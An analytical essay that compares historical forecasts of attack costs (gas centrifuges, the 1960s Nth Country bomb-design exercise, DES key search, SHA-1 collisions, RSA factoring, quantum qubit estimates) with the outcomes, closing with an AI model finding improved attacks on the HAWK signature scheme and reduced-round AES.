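Like McNamara, other American officials expected the cost of a bomb to fall. Since 1960 they had been worrying about the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that looked likely to be much cheaper than the enormous wartime plants. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that in February 1960 Union Carbide gave the Atomic Energy Commission estimates of how long it would take to produce bomb material with centrifuges. It estimated about 5 years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, 6.5 for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and 8 for a non-industrial one, which would also need outside help. An official at the commission thought 20 to 30 more countries had the necessary skills.

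The United States responded by agreeing with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands during 1960 and 1961 that all four would classify their work on centrifuges. John McCone, who chaired the commission, doubted that they could keep the technology under control but thought it "worth trying". In 1964 Union Carbide lengthened its estimates to 8 years for an industrial country and 9 for an intermediate one, or 5 and 7 if they knew something of American progress, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). By the company's estimates, secrecy would delay a country by two or three years. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch plant. Pakistan used them in its own programme, and Khan's network later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

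R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist and former State Department adviser, has compared these fears with what followed more fully than anyone else. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry advanced well beyond what the largely unchanged centrifuges required.

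Even early programmes could be small. In the 1960s Union Carbide ran a trial for the commission in which, according to Kemp, no more than 15 people got a group of centrifuges working together within 15 months. They had an existing design, a government paid for the work, and the trial was not meant to produce material for weapons. Still, a forecaster who expected every later programme to need plants as large as the wartime ones would have been badly wrong.

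The officials of 1960 were therefore broadly right that the ability to enrich uranium would spread, and right to worry about relying on secrecy to prevent it. But most of the countries that gained the ability did not build weapons. Kemp thinks many were content to know that they could. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, which he thinks still hold back more advanced centrifuges and can make things harder for a badly organised programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their institutions could not run a research and development project, a problem that money alone did not fix.

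His findings cover states, which can host and protect a programme on their own territory. They also do not show that costs always fall as promised. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes an American effort to enrich uranium with lasers, which its owner abandoned in 1999 after 27 years of work and more than $2 billion in spending.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an exercise on a different barrier, the knowledge needed to design a bomb. The exercise tested whether a few capable physicists without access to secrets could produce a credible weapon design for an "Nth country", the officials' term for the next unknown country to get the bomb. The weapon had to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

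The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records that the government has released. Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use only public literature. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that they could not tell from members' expressions whether they were on the right track.

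The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three, and for part of that time only two people worked on it. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told him their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

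The exercise isolated one barrier, design knowledge, and found it lower than many people had supposed, but it left out most of the others. The three men were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank, when asked, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. They also had the laboratory's computers and did not have to hide their work. The exercise assumed that their imaginary country had workshops and a production complex. Frank warned that even stolen blueprints would not easily transfer understanding, which is the problem of tacit knowledge.

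Above all, the team never had to obtain nuclear material. An appendix to the report called this the "major expense" and put the typical cost at $60 million for the facilities, plus about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. These sums were a tiny fraction of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which suggests that building a bomb had become much cheaper for later builders than it was for the first. A small state in the 1960s could have met these costs, but three physicists could not have supplied the money, the staff or the site.

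### Groups below the state

People have since cited the exercise in arguments about terrorism, which it was not designed to address. Selden said that a terrorist group could "certainly" develop a nuclear weapon, provided that it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Those conditions narrow his claim, because a group that met them would have some of the resources of a state.

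The usual reply is that knowledge has not been the main barrier for a long time. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material "the most significant barrier" to the spread of nuclear weapons, and Robichaud also treats the material as the limiting factor. Producing it takes an industry that a group without territory would struggle to build or conceal, so the fear after the Cold War was that the former Soviet Union would lose control of weapons and material it already had. Whether small groups can get the bomb depends partly on how well governments guard their stocks, and the price of a new plant is a poor guide to that.

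Pelopidas is sceptical of how experts have treated nuclear terrorism. He writes that most of them consider it the least likely form of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, yet the debate has moved from whether terrorist groups are able and willing to build a bomb to how to stop them. He thinks this shift extends to groups the old assumption that the number of nuclear powers must keep rising, which had already proved wrong for states. No group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, though that may be partly because few have seriously tried.

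## Code-breaking with a known attack: DES and SHA-1

Whether a country built a bomb depended on its politics, its institutions and its access to uranium as well as on the price. Breaking a well-designed code depends mostly on computing power, which anyone can buy. If everyone knows how the attack works and only the computers get cheaper, a forecaster can calculate years ahead what the attack will cost and judge who could afford it. Cryptographers did this for two American government standards, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 and the later SHA-1. Researchers have since broken both in public, so we can check their forecasts.

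### Trying every key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Designers normally publish the scrambling method, so security depends on keeping the key secret. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has a scrambled message and knows part of the original text can try one key after another until one unscrambles the message into text that matches the known part. This is a brute-force attack, and each bit added to the key doubles the work.

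The cost is easy to calculate because the attacker can share the keys out among any number of chips, which need no contact with each other while they search. On average the right key turns up halfway through. If *n* chips each test *s* keys per second, the average time to find a key of *k* bits is:

average time in seconds = 2^*k* ÷ (2 × *n* × *s*)

Doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the price and halves the time the attack takes. A forecaster can therefore estimate both from little more than the price and speed of one chip, whereas nobody in 1941 could have written such a simple formula for a uranium plant.

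The formula gives the cost of breaking a code only if nobody finds a practical shortcut. In the early 1990s researchers found two attacks on DES that were faster than brute force in theory, but both required the attacker to study trillions of texts. Landau (2000) points out in *Standing the Test of Time* that cheaper chips, rather than these attacks, finally broke DES.

### The dispute of 1976

The National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the US government, published the proposed DES in March 1975. Two months later Whitfield Diffie, then a researcher at Stanford, judged in *Preliminary Remarks on the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Standard Encryption Algorithm* (1975) that a machine to search all the keys would strain the budget of a large intelligence agency but probably not exceed it. According to his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he first estimated that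 a machine that took a week would cost $650 million. He and his colleague Martin Hellman soon lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that took a day.

The design that Diffie and Hellman eventually published in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977) had a million chips that each tested a million keys per second. By the formula above, it would find a key in ten hours on average. They put the cost at about $5,000 per key and expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years, since computing was becoming ten times cheaper every five years.

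The Bureau held two workshops on DES before the paper came out. Diffie presented the design at the first, in August 1976, to about 20 specialists from industry, universities and government. They drew up six designs of their own, which Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, lists with costs and odds:

| Design | Ready by | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success |
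|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified supercomputer | 1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | Not given |
| Machine made from standard parts | 1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% |
| Modified future supercomputer | 1982 | $10–12 million | 5–12 years | 60–70% |
| Twenty purpose-built machines | 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% |
| Experimental superconducting circuits | 1990 | $50 million | 20 hours | 10% |
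| A million fast chips | 1990 | $72 million | 20 hours | 10–20% |

Most of the disagreement was about the speed and price of the chips. Diffie and Hellman assumed a cheap chip that tested a key every microsecond, and the specialists replied that an affordable DES chip of 1976 would take 40 microseconds or more. They also thought that chips ordered by the million would cost closer to $100 each than $10. The price was a serious objection to the $20 million figure, but the speed mattered less, because a million of the slower chips would still have found a key in about 17 days on average.

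The workshop's summary said that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. It left out two less reassuring estimates. The same table gave a 60% chance that by 1982 somebody could build a machine for $13.5 million that would find any key within three months, and many secrets stay valuable for longer than that. Henry McDonald of Bell Laboratories, who had proposed the $4 million machine, added that at the current rate of progress, such a machine would need only about a month in eight years' time.

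By the second workshop, in September, the estimate had become "at least $72 million" (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*). However, the first workshop had also listed a $50 million machine. One participant put the cost at about $200 million and said that such a machine "would never be built". The participant was evidently Walter Tuchman of IBM, which had designed DES, since he made the same points in the recorded discussion. Hellman objected that IBM's own analysts had produced a much lower figure. Another IBM employee replied that the analysts had left out the cost of development.

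Most participants concluded that a 56-bit key was adequate for business at the time, though some objected strongly enough to have their dissent recorded. Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories came closest to specifying what kind of attacker could break DES. He thought it was safe from people with purely economic motives but not from those with political or military aims. Diffie and Hellman would largely have agreed about 1976, when building their proposed machine would also have taken an intelligence agency. They disagreed about how long that would last, which mattered because a standard can stay in use for decades.

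The disagreement over cost was also small when measured in key length. Hellman's and Tuchman's estimates differed by a factor of ten, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the gap was equivalent to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A key four bits longer would have raised the cost of Diffie and Hellman's machine from $20 million to $320 million for the same speed. Chip makers told the workshops that a longer key could delay their products by a year or two, and the Bureau kept the key at 56 bits.

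### Prices by size of attacker

Proposed machines for breaking DES kept getting cheaper. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecoms laboratory, described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. In the abstract of *Efficient DES Key Search*, he explained that he used mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. Wiener remarked that a director at his company could have hidden the cost in a departmental budget, which suggests that a company could easily have afforded the project.

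*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four other specialists, January 1996) sets out the cost of an attack for each class of attacker. It covers two kinds of hardware besides ordinary computers. Programmable chips are sold off the shelf, and a buyer can configure them for a particular task. Custom chips do only one task and are much faster for the money, but somebody has to pay to design them and order them in bulk.

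| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a DES key, programmable chips | Average time, custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | $400 | 38 years | – |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | – |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours |
| Large company | $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | – | 12 seconds |

This is a full forecast by actor tier, with a budget and a time for each. It also shows that "within reach" is a matter of degree, since a small business that needed 556 days to find a key could read an old contract but not last week's bid. The forecast covers criminals too, because the group assumed that an organised crime operation could buy the same custom chips as a major corporation.

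Blaze and colleagues projected future computing power using Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months. That gives about 13 doublings in 20 years, so they added 14 bits to the 75 they thought necessary in 1996 and recommended keys of at least 90 bits. Encrypting with a long key takes hardly more computing than with a short one, so the extra bits added little work for the defender.

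That June, a critique of the paper circulated in Congress, apparently from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. It estimated that research and development for a first machine would cost around $10 million, and said that custom chips typically cost $1,000 each, not the $10 the cryptographers had assumed.

### What officials said and what a charity built

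American officials were then defending limits on exporting strong encryption, and their case was stronger if DES looked hard to break. At a House hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. Crowell replied, "64 bits, 7,000 years." In early 1998, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that breaking one DES message had taken 14,000 ordinary computers over four months, and that the FBI obviously did not have such resources.

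Crowell's answer may have been reasonable for a Cray. A DES key is eight bits shorter than the one he described, so by his reckoning the same machine would have needed about 27 years. But nobody who seriously wanted DES keys would have bought a Cray, because much of a supercomputer's price goes toward memory and fast connections between processors, which a key search hardly uses. Litt's figures were also a poor guide to what an attacker would spend, since they came from a public contest in which volunteers lent their computers over the internet.

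The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a charity that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to settle the matter. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes about 1,500 custom chips controlled by an ordinary PC. The core team of fewer than ten people, all part-time, finished in about eighteen months, much of it spent on preliminary research. Volunteers wrote the software. The budget was about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials.

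In July 1998 the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because it had searched only a quarter of the possible keys and was designed to take 4.5 days on average. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

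The machine also showed that a small group could break DES in secret. Volunteers had already shown that the computation was feasible, but they used a network of other people's computers. Diffie observed that such a network is fine for winning a contest but useless for real spying, because a spy has to keep the work private. EFF's machine was in effect an unofficial demonstration exercise, except that EFF published the complete design. EFF called it the first unclassified machine of its kind, so the year an intelligence agency first built one remains unknown.

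### How the DES forecasts compare

Because time and money trade off almost in proportion, all these forecasts can be expressed as the cost of a machine that finds a key in ten hours on average. EFF's machine was designed to take 108 hours, so a ten-hour version would have needed about eleven times the materials, or $1.4 million, plus the same $80,000 for design. The total of roughly $1.5 million is probably somewhat too high, since a buyer of 16,000 chips would have got a better price per chip than a buyer of 1,500.

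| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Year the machine would be ready | Cost of a ten-hour machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman | 1976 | About 1977 | $20 million |
| Tuchman | 1976 | 1981 at the earliest | About $200 million |
| First workshop | 1976 | 1990 | $72 million |
| Robert Jueneman | 1981 | 1985 | $50,000 |
| Wiener | 1993 | 1993 | $350,000 |
| Blaze and colleagues | 1996 | 1996 | $90,000 |
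| *EFF's machine, scaled up* | | *1998* | *$1.5 million* |

Jueneman, who worked for a satellite company, had predicted that half a million dollars would buy a key every hour by 1985. His figure was too low by a factor of about 30, and the two from the 1990s were too low by factors of about 4 and 17. The true errors were larger because chips had improved by 1998. The estimates from the 1970s are harder to judge because nobody tried to build the machines proposed then, but the workshop's estimate for 1990 does look much too high. In 1993, Wiener's design would have done the same work for about a two-hundredth of the price, and even if he was too optimistic by a factor of ten, a twentyfold gap remains.

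Diffie and Hellman were right that the workshops had underestimated how far the price of the attack would fall, but they expected it to become cheap much too soon. If the price had fallen tenfold every five years, as they predicted, their $20 million machine would have cost $200,000 by 1987. In 1998 it would still have cost several times that, even after allowing for inflation. Either the price fell more slowly than they thought or $20 million was too low to begin with, and the chip makers' objections suggest that the low starting figure was at least part of the reason.

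EFF's cost per custom chip fell between the two estimates made in 1996. Its materials cost about $87 per chip, including the boards, power supplies and cooling. The NSA's estimate of $1,000 was therefore more than ten times too high for this purpose, while the $10 estimated by Blaze and colleagues was too low for a small order. EFF's chips were also only about a third as fast as Blaze and colleagues had assumed. The NSA's estimate for development was much less accurate than its estimate per chip, at $10 million against EFF's $80,000. An agency building to its own standards might have spent millions, but the 1996 argument was about attackers that were not agencies.

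Despite these errors, the 1996 table had the right tier. It listed an average time of three hours for a corporate department with $300,000, while in practice a charity with a slightly smaller budget needed days. For most purposes, the message is equally insecure either way. The officials got the tier wrong in their testimony because they priced the attack using hardware that no sensible attacker would use.

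Blaze and colleagues also made a forecast that allows a cleaner check. They predicted that in ten years $10,000 would be enough to find a DES key in "less than a week". They assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, which over ten years would cut the search from 556 days to about 5.5. In 2006 teams at the German universities of Bochum and Kiel built COPACOBANA, a machine with 120 programmable chips that cost just under $10,000. It needed slightly less than nine days on average, and 6.4 days after its builders made it faster. The first version took about 1.6 times as long as calculated, a delay of about one year at this rate of progress.

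That is a very good result for a ten-year forecast, and much better than the estimate the group made at the same time for custom chips. The difference is probably because anyone could buy the programmable chip for $200 in 1996 and measure its speed, whereas the custom chip existed only as a design. Moore's law also happened to hold for the whole decade.

EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, had made a bolder prediction in 1998, that within five years a teenager might build a DES cracker for a school science fair. Eight years later, COPACOBANA was still the work of two university teams. But by July 2012, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, the public could recover a DES key in about 24 hours through an online service, without building a machine.

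### Fingerprints instead of keys

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of bits (160 for SHA-1) that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. A hash function has no key, and there is nothing to unscramble. People use hash functions to check that nobody has altered a file, and a digital signature normally covers the fingerprint rather than the whole document.

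The danger is a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. A forger who has such a pair can get the harmless file signed and then attach that signature to the other. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012) explains that criminals or governments could use collisions to impersonate secure websites, and that the spying program Flame had already exploited one in MD5, an older hash function.

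Any two files with the same fingerprint make a collision, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so finding a collision by brute force takes only about 2⁸⁰ attempts for a 160-bit fingerprint. Researchers had known since 2005 that SHA-1 had a weakness. By 2012 the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens had an attack that needed only about 2⁶⁰ operations, about a millionth as many. Nobody had yet carried it out, because even that much computing was too expensive.

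### Walker's calculation

In October 2012 Jesse Walker, a researcher at the chip maker Intel, worked out when the attack would become affordable. Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, reprinted the calculation on his blog. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, had been one of the seven authors of the 1996 table. Walker rounded everything to powers of two, which makes the steps easy to follow:

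1. One SHA-1 operation takes about 2¹⁴ processor cycles, so the attack needs 2⁶⁰ × 2¹⁴ = 2⁷⁴ cycles.
2. One processor core runs 2³¹ cycles per second. A server with four processors of eight cores each runs 2³⁶.
3. A year has about 2²⁵ seconds, so one server delivers 2⁶¹ cycles in a year.
4. The attack therefore takes 2⁷⁴ ÷ 2⁶¹ = 2¹³ server-years, or 8,192.
5. Amazon rented out servers for about $0.04 an hour, or $350 a year, which brings the total to about $2.77 million.

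He then assumed that rents would stay the same while servers doubled in power every 18 months, so the cost would fall to a quarter every three years.

| Year | Server-years needed | Cost | Who could afford it, in Walker's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8,192 | $2.77 million | – |
| 2015 | 2,048 | $700,000 | – |
| 2018 | 512 | $173,000 | An organised crime syndicate |
| 2021 | 128 | $43,000 | A university research project |

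Walker attached a sum of money to each tier, which makes the tiers less arbitrary because readers can dispute the sums. He wanted people to start replacing SHA-1 at once, and warned that the need was probably more urgent than his figures suggested, because they covered only ordinary processors and left out graphics cards, custom hardware and any improvement in the attack.

### What a collision cost

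Three years later Stevens and two colleagues, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin, broke the inner component of SHA-1 in ten days on 64 graphics cards. They estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 on rented cards. Walker's figure for 2015 was six to nine times as high, which is an error of about four to five years at the rate of progress he assumed. The lower cost put the attack within the budget he had assumed for organised crime three years earlier than he predicted.

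The estimate came when the companies that issue and check website certificates were about to vote on whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates for another year, as Schneier's *SHA-1 Freestart Collision* reported. The researchers urged them not to allow the extra year, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal. The extra year would have looked fairly safe under Walker's forecast.

In February 2017, Stevens and others at CWI, a Dutch research institute, and at Google published the first SHA-1 collision, which took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 operations to find. They estimated that renting the hardware for the larger of the two stages would cost $560,000 at Amazon's normal price, or $110,000 if the attacker waited for spare capacity. Walker's method gives roughly $300,000 for that year, in the middle of this range, so by this measure he was about right. The 2015 estimate was too low unless the attacker could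 get the discount.

By January 2020 Peyrin and Gaëtan Leurent had improved the attack and estimated that a collision would cost about $11,000, compared with about $69,000 for 2020 on Walker's curve. They also carried out a harder version, in which the forger chooses how both files begin. They paid about $75,000 for it, partly because renting hardware was more expensive at the time, but estimated that it could be done for $45,000. Two academics had therefore produced something harder than a simple collision a year before Walker expected a university to be able to afford a simple one. No criminal group is known to have produced a SHA-1 collision, but a successful forger would have had no reason to announce it.

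Graphics cards and a better attack, both of which Walker had said he left out, account for most of the gap in 2020. Within hours, readers of Schneier's blog pointed out other problems with his starting figure. Ilya Albrekht noted that a recent Intel processor needed only about 2⁸ cycles for one SHA-1 operation, so Walker's figure of 2¹⁴ made the attack look more than 50 times too expensive. Kevin Bowling objected that the server Amazon rented out for four cents an hour was far smaller than the one in Walker's calculation, an error that made the attack look about ten times too cheap. The 2017 collision then took about eight times as many operations as Walker had assumed.

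Walker's figure for 2017 was close partly by luck, because his errors nearly cancelled. The last two multiply to a factor of about 80 in one direction, and the first was a factor of more than 50 in the other. Forecasters of the atomic bomb also multiplied two uncertain numbers, but their errors mostly went in the same direction. Responding to criticism, Walker said that his model could be wrong in many ways and that anyone who found a mistake should fix it.

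SHA-1's end was more gradual than MIT Technology Review had expected. The magazine had thought a sudden breakthrough would come long before computers became cheap enough for Walker's forecast to come true. Schneier gives three reasons why attacks get cheaper: faster computers, which are generally predictable; adjustments to existing attacks, which are somewhat predictable; and new attacks, which are not predictable at all. He counts the switch to graphics cards as an adjustment. Cryptographers had seen something similar with DES, when special hardware invalidated estimates that relied on a Cray.

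## Factoring, quantum computers and AI-found attacks on encryption

Cheaper chips made it practical to break DES with an old method of attack. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, but mathematicians sometimes find better ways to solve them. Forecasting the cost of an attack on such encryption therefore requires predicting discoveries as well as the price of computing.

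RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented at MIT in 1977, is the best-known example. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor their product, which means recovering the two primes. An RSA public key contains such a product, and anyone who factors it can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature.

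### From 40 quadrillion years to eight months

In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his *Scientific American* column. He printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Gardner also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a slightly shorter number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced that they had factored RSA-129 and decrypted the message. About 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 computers over eight months.

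Faster computers explain only a little of this error. When the inventors published their system in a journal in 1978, they gave a formula for the work that a good factoring method would need, where *n* is the number to be factored:

steps = e^√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 19,000 years at a million steps per second. The volunteers' computers carried out roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions. A step takes more than one instruction, so the formula overestimated the work by a factor of roughly four or more, which is a good result for a forecast made 16 years ahead. The magazine's figure must have assumed a much slower method. It was out of date within a year, but people kept quoting it.

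The inventors also recommended using numbers of about 200 digits, to leave a margin for future developments. That advice held for 27 years, until a German team factored a 200-digit challenge number in May 2005.

### Forecasts that came too early

After 1994 the forecasters made the opposite mistake. In *The Future of Integer Factorization* (1995), Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories compared the work needed to factor numbers of various lengths with the computing power an attacker might gather. He treated an open project with volunteers separately from a covert attack, which would have fewer machines. Even his most conservative projection was that researchers would factor a 768-bit number by about 2004, compared with the 426 bits of RSA-129. Thorsten Kleinjung and twelve colleagues factored one, RSA-768, in December 2009, about five years later than projected.

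Richard Brent, a computer scientist then at Oxford, fitted a line to past records in 2000:

year of record = 13.24 × *D*^(1/3) + 1928.6

Here *D* is the number of decimal digits. The cube root comes from the number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring large numbers. The logarithm of the work it requires grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly over time, and so does the cube root of the record length.

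| Number | Bits | Digits | Date on Brent's line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 663 | 200 | Start of 2006 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 232 | End of 2009 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 240 | Late 2010 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 250 | Start of 2012 | February 2020 |
| Any 1,024-bit RSA number | 1,024 | 309 | Early 2018 | None known |

RSA-768 was factored nine years after Brent drew his line, within about a month of the date the line gave. The line's date for the next record was about nine years too early. The 829-bit record set in February 2020 stood for at least five years.

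Kleinjung and his colleagues made a similar forecast in 2010. They thought it "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit number well within the next decade, and advised people to stop using keys of that length within three to four years. They also estimated that this would be about a thousand times harder than factoring a 768-bit number. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years. Doing it within a decade would therefore have required a larger budget or a better method as well as faster chips.

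Neither came. Factoring RSA-768 took the equivalent of roughly 2,000 years of computing on one processor core, and RSA-250 took about 2,700, on newer processors. Researchers also had less reason to try after 2007, when RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm, ended its factoring challenge and withdrew its prizes, including $100,000 for a 1,024-bit number. The record therefore partly reflects how much effort academics chose to put in.

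A government might spend far more. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, David Adrian and colleagues (2015) studied a related problem whose difficulty also protects internet traffic. They estimated that special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could solve a 1,024-bit case in a year, which they considered affordable for an agency like the NSA. No agency has announced factoring a 1,024-bit number, but if one has done so secretly, Brent's date could be right.

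Attackers now need far fewer resources to break shorter keys. In 1999 an international team needed about 300 computers and several months to factor a 512-bit number for the first time. By 2015 Luke Valenta and colleagues could factor one in about four hours with $75 of rented computing.

### Counting qubits

In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers expect to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. The usual measure of difficulty is the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, which uses a common key length.

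In 2012 the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA encryption was about a billion. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, for a machine that would take eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered it again, to under a million, for a machine that would take less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design with under 100,000.

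Better hardware did not cause the drop from 20 million to one million, because Gidney made the same assumptions about error rates and speed both times. He improved the algorithm and the error correction, but he also accepted a slower machine. Multiplying qubits by hours shows how much of the gain came from waiting longer:

2019: 20 million qubits × 8 hours = 160 million qubit-hours

2025: at most 1 million qubits × 168 hours = at most 168 million qubit-hours

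By this measure the two designs are about equally demanding. The newer one is much more realistic, though, because nobody can build 20 million good qubits, while waiting a week is easy if the machine stays stable. Iceberg's design uses a different kind of error correction, which encodes a larger number of reliable qubits in the same number of physical ones. But it needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to make on some types of chip.

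Extrapolating the trend would work badly here. The estimate fell at least twentyfold in the six years to 2025 and about another tenfold in the following nine months. Two more tenfold drops would bring it to 1,000 qubits, fewer than Gidney's algorithm would need even if no qubit ever made an error, so the decline has to slow down, but nobody knows at what number.

### Elliptic curves and the price of the machine

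Elliptic-curve cryptography does many of the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key, such as one on the widely used curve P-256, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break on an ordinary computer. The shorter keys also make the problem smaller for a quantum computer, so estimates for elliptic curves don't apply to RSA.

Two estimates came out at the end of March 2026. Google researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. A group from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that about 26,000 qubits made of single atoms could do it in a few days, and that as few as 10,000 would be enough for a slower attack. These attacks take longer because atoms are slower to operate than superconducting circuits, and because a smaller machine has to carry out more of the steps one after another.

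A machine that can break a key in minutes could forge a signature while a payment is still going through. One that needs three days per key could break about 120 a year, so its owner would save it for valuable targets.

None of these estimates includes the price of the machine. Converting a qubit count into an actor tier requires a cost per qubit, and nobody has a reliable one for machines of this size, which do not exist yet. The cost could also differ greatly between qubits made from atoms and those made from superconducting circuits. Private companies are building quantum computers, and some already rent out their small machines over the internet, so a later user might pay a rental fee instead of buying a machine. That user would also need the owner to agree to run the attack.

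The date matters even before a machine exists. NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expresses the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and an attack will be available in *z* years, some of the secrets will leak whenever

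*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to replace its systems is already too late if the attack is 24 years away. Waiting for an accurate forecast is therefore risky, because defenders have to start long before the attack becomes possible.

### Finding an attack and carrying it out

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved several such standards. In 2026 AI systems began finding weaknesses in new and old cryptography alike, which makes it necessary to separate two costs. If *F* is the cost of finding an attack and *E* the cost of carrying it out once, then

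cost of *N* attacks = *F* + *N* × *E*

For DES, *F*, the effort of finding an attack, was close to zero because everybody knew how to try keys. For RSA, mathematicians did this work over several decades and published what they found, which left later attackers with only *E*, the effort of carrying out the attack. AI can greatly reduce *F* without changing who can carry out the attack, as long as *E* remains out of reach.

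In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from its model Mythos. One concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic, Mythos took 60 hours to improve the best known attack on HAWK, "effectively cutting its key strength in half". CyberScoop reports that the model worked with a human researcher, and that doubling the key size to restore the lost security would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

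Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the steps needed to break it from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, the square root. If chips double in speed every 18 months, an attacker would have to wait 96 years to gain as much from better hardware. A forecast based on the price of computing could not have included a change like that.

Nobody could exploit the result, because HAWK was only a candidate. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though Anthropic had shown them the work in June.

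The other July result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001. AES with its shortest key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full version has. Mythos improved an attack on the seven-round version, but the full ten-round version is unaffected. Even against seven rounds, an attacker would need the victim's system to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion texts per second.

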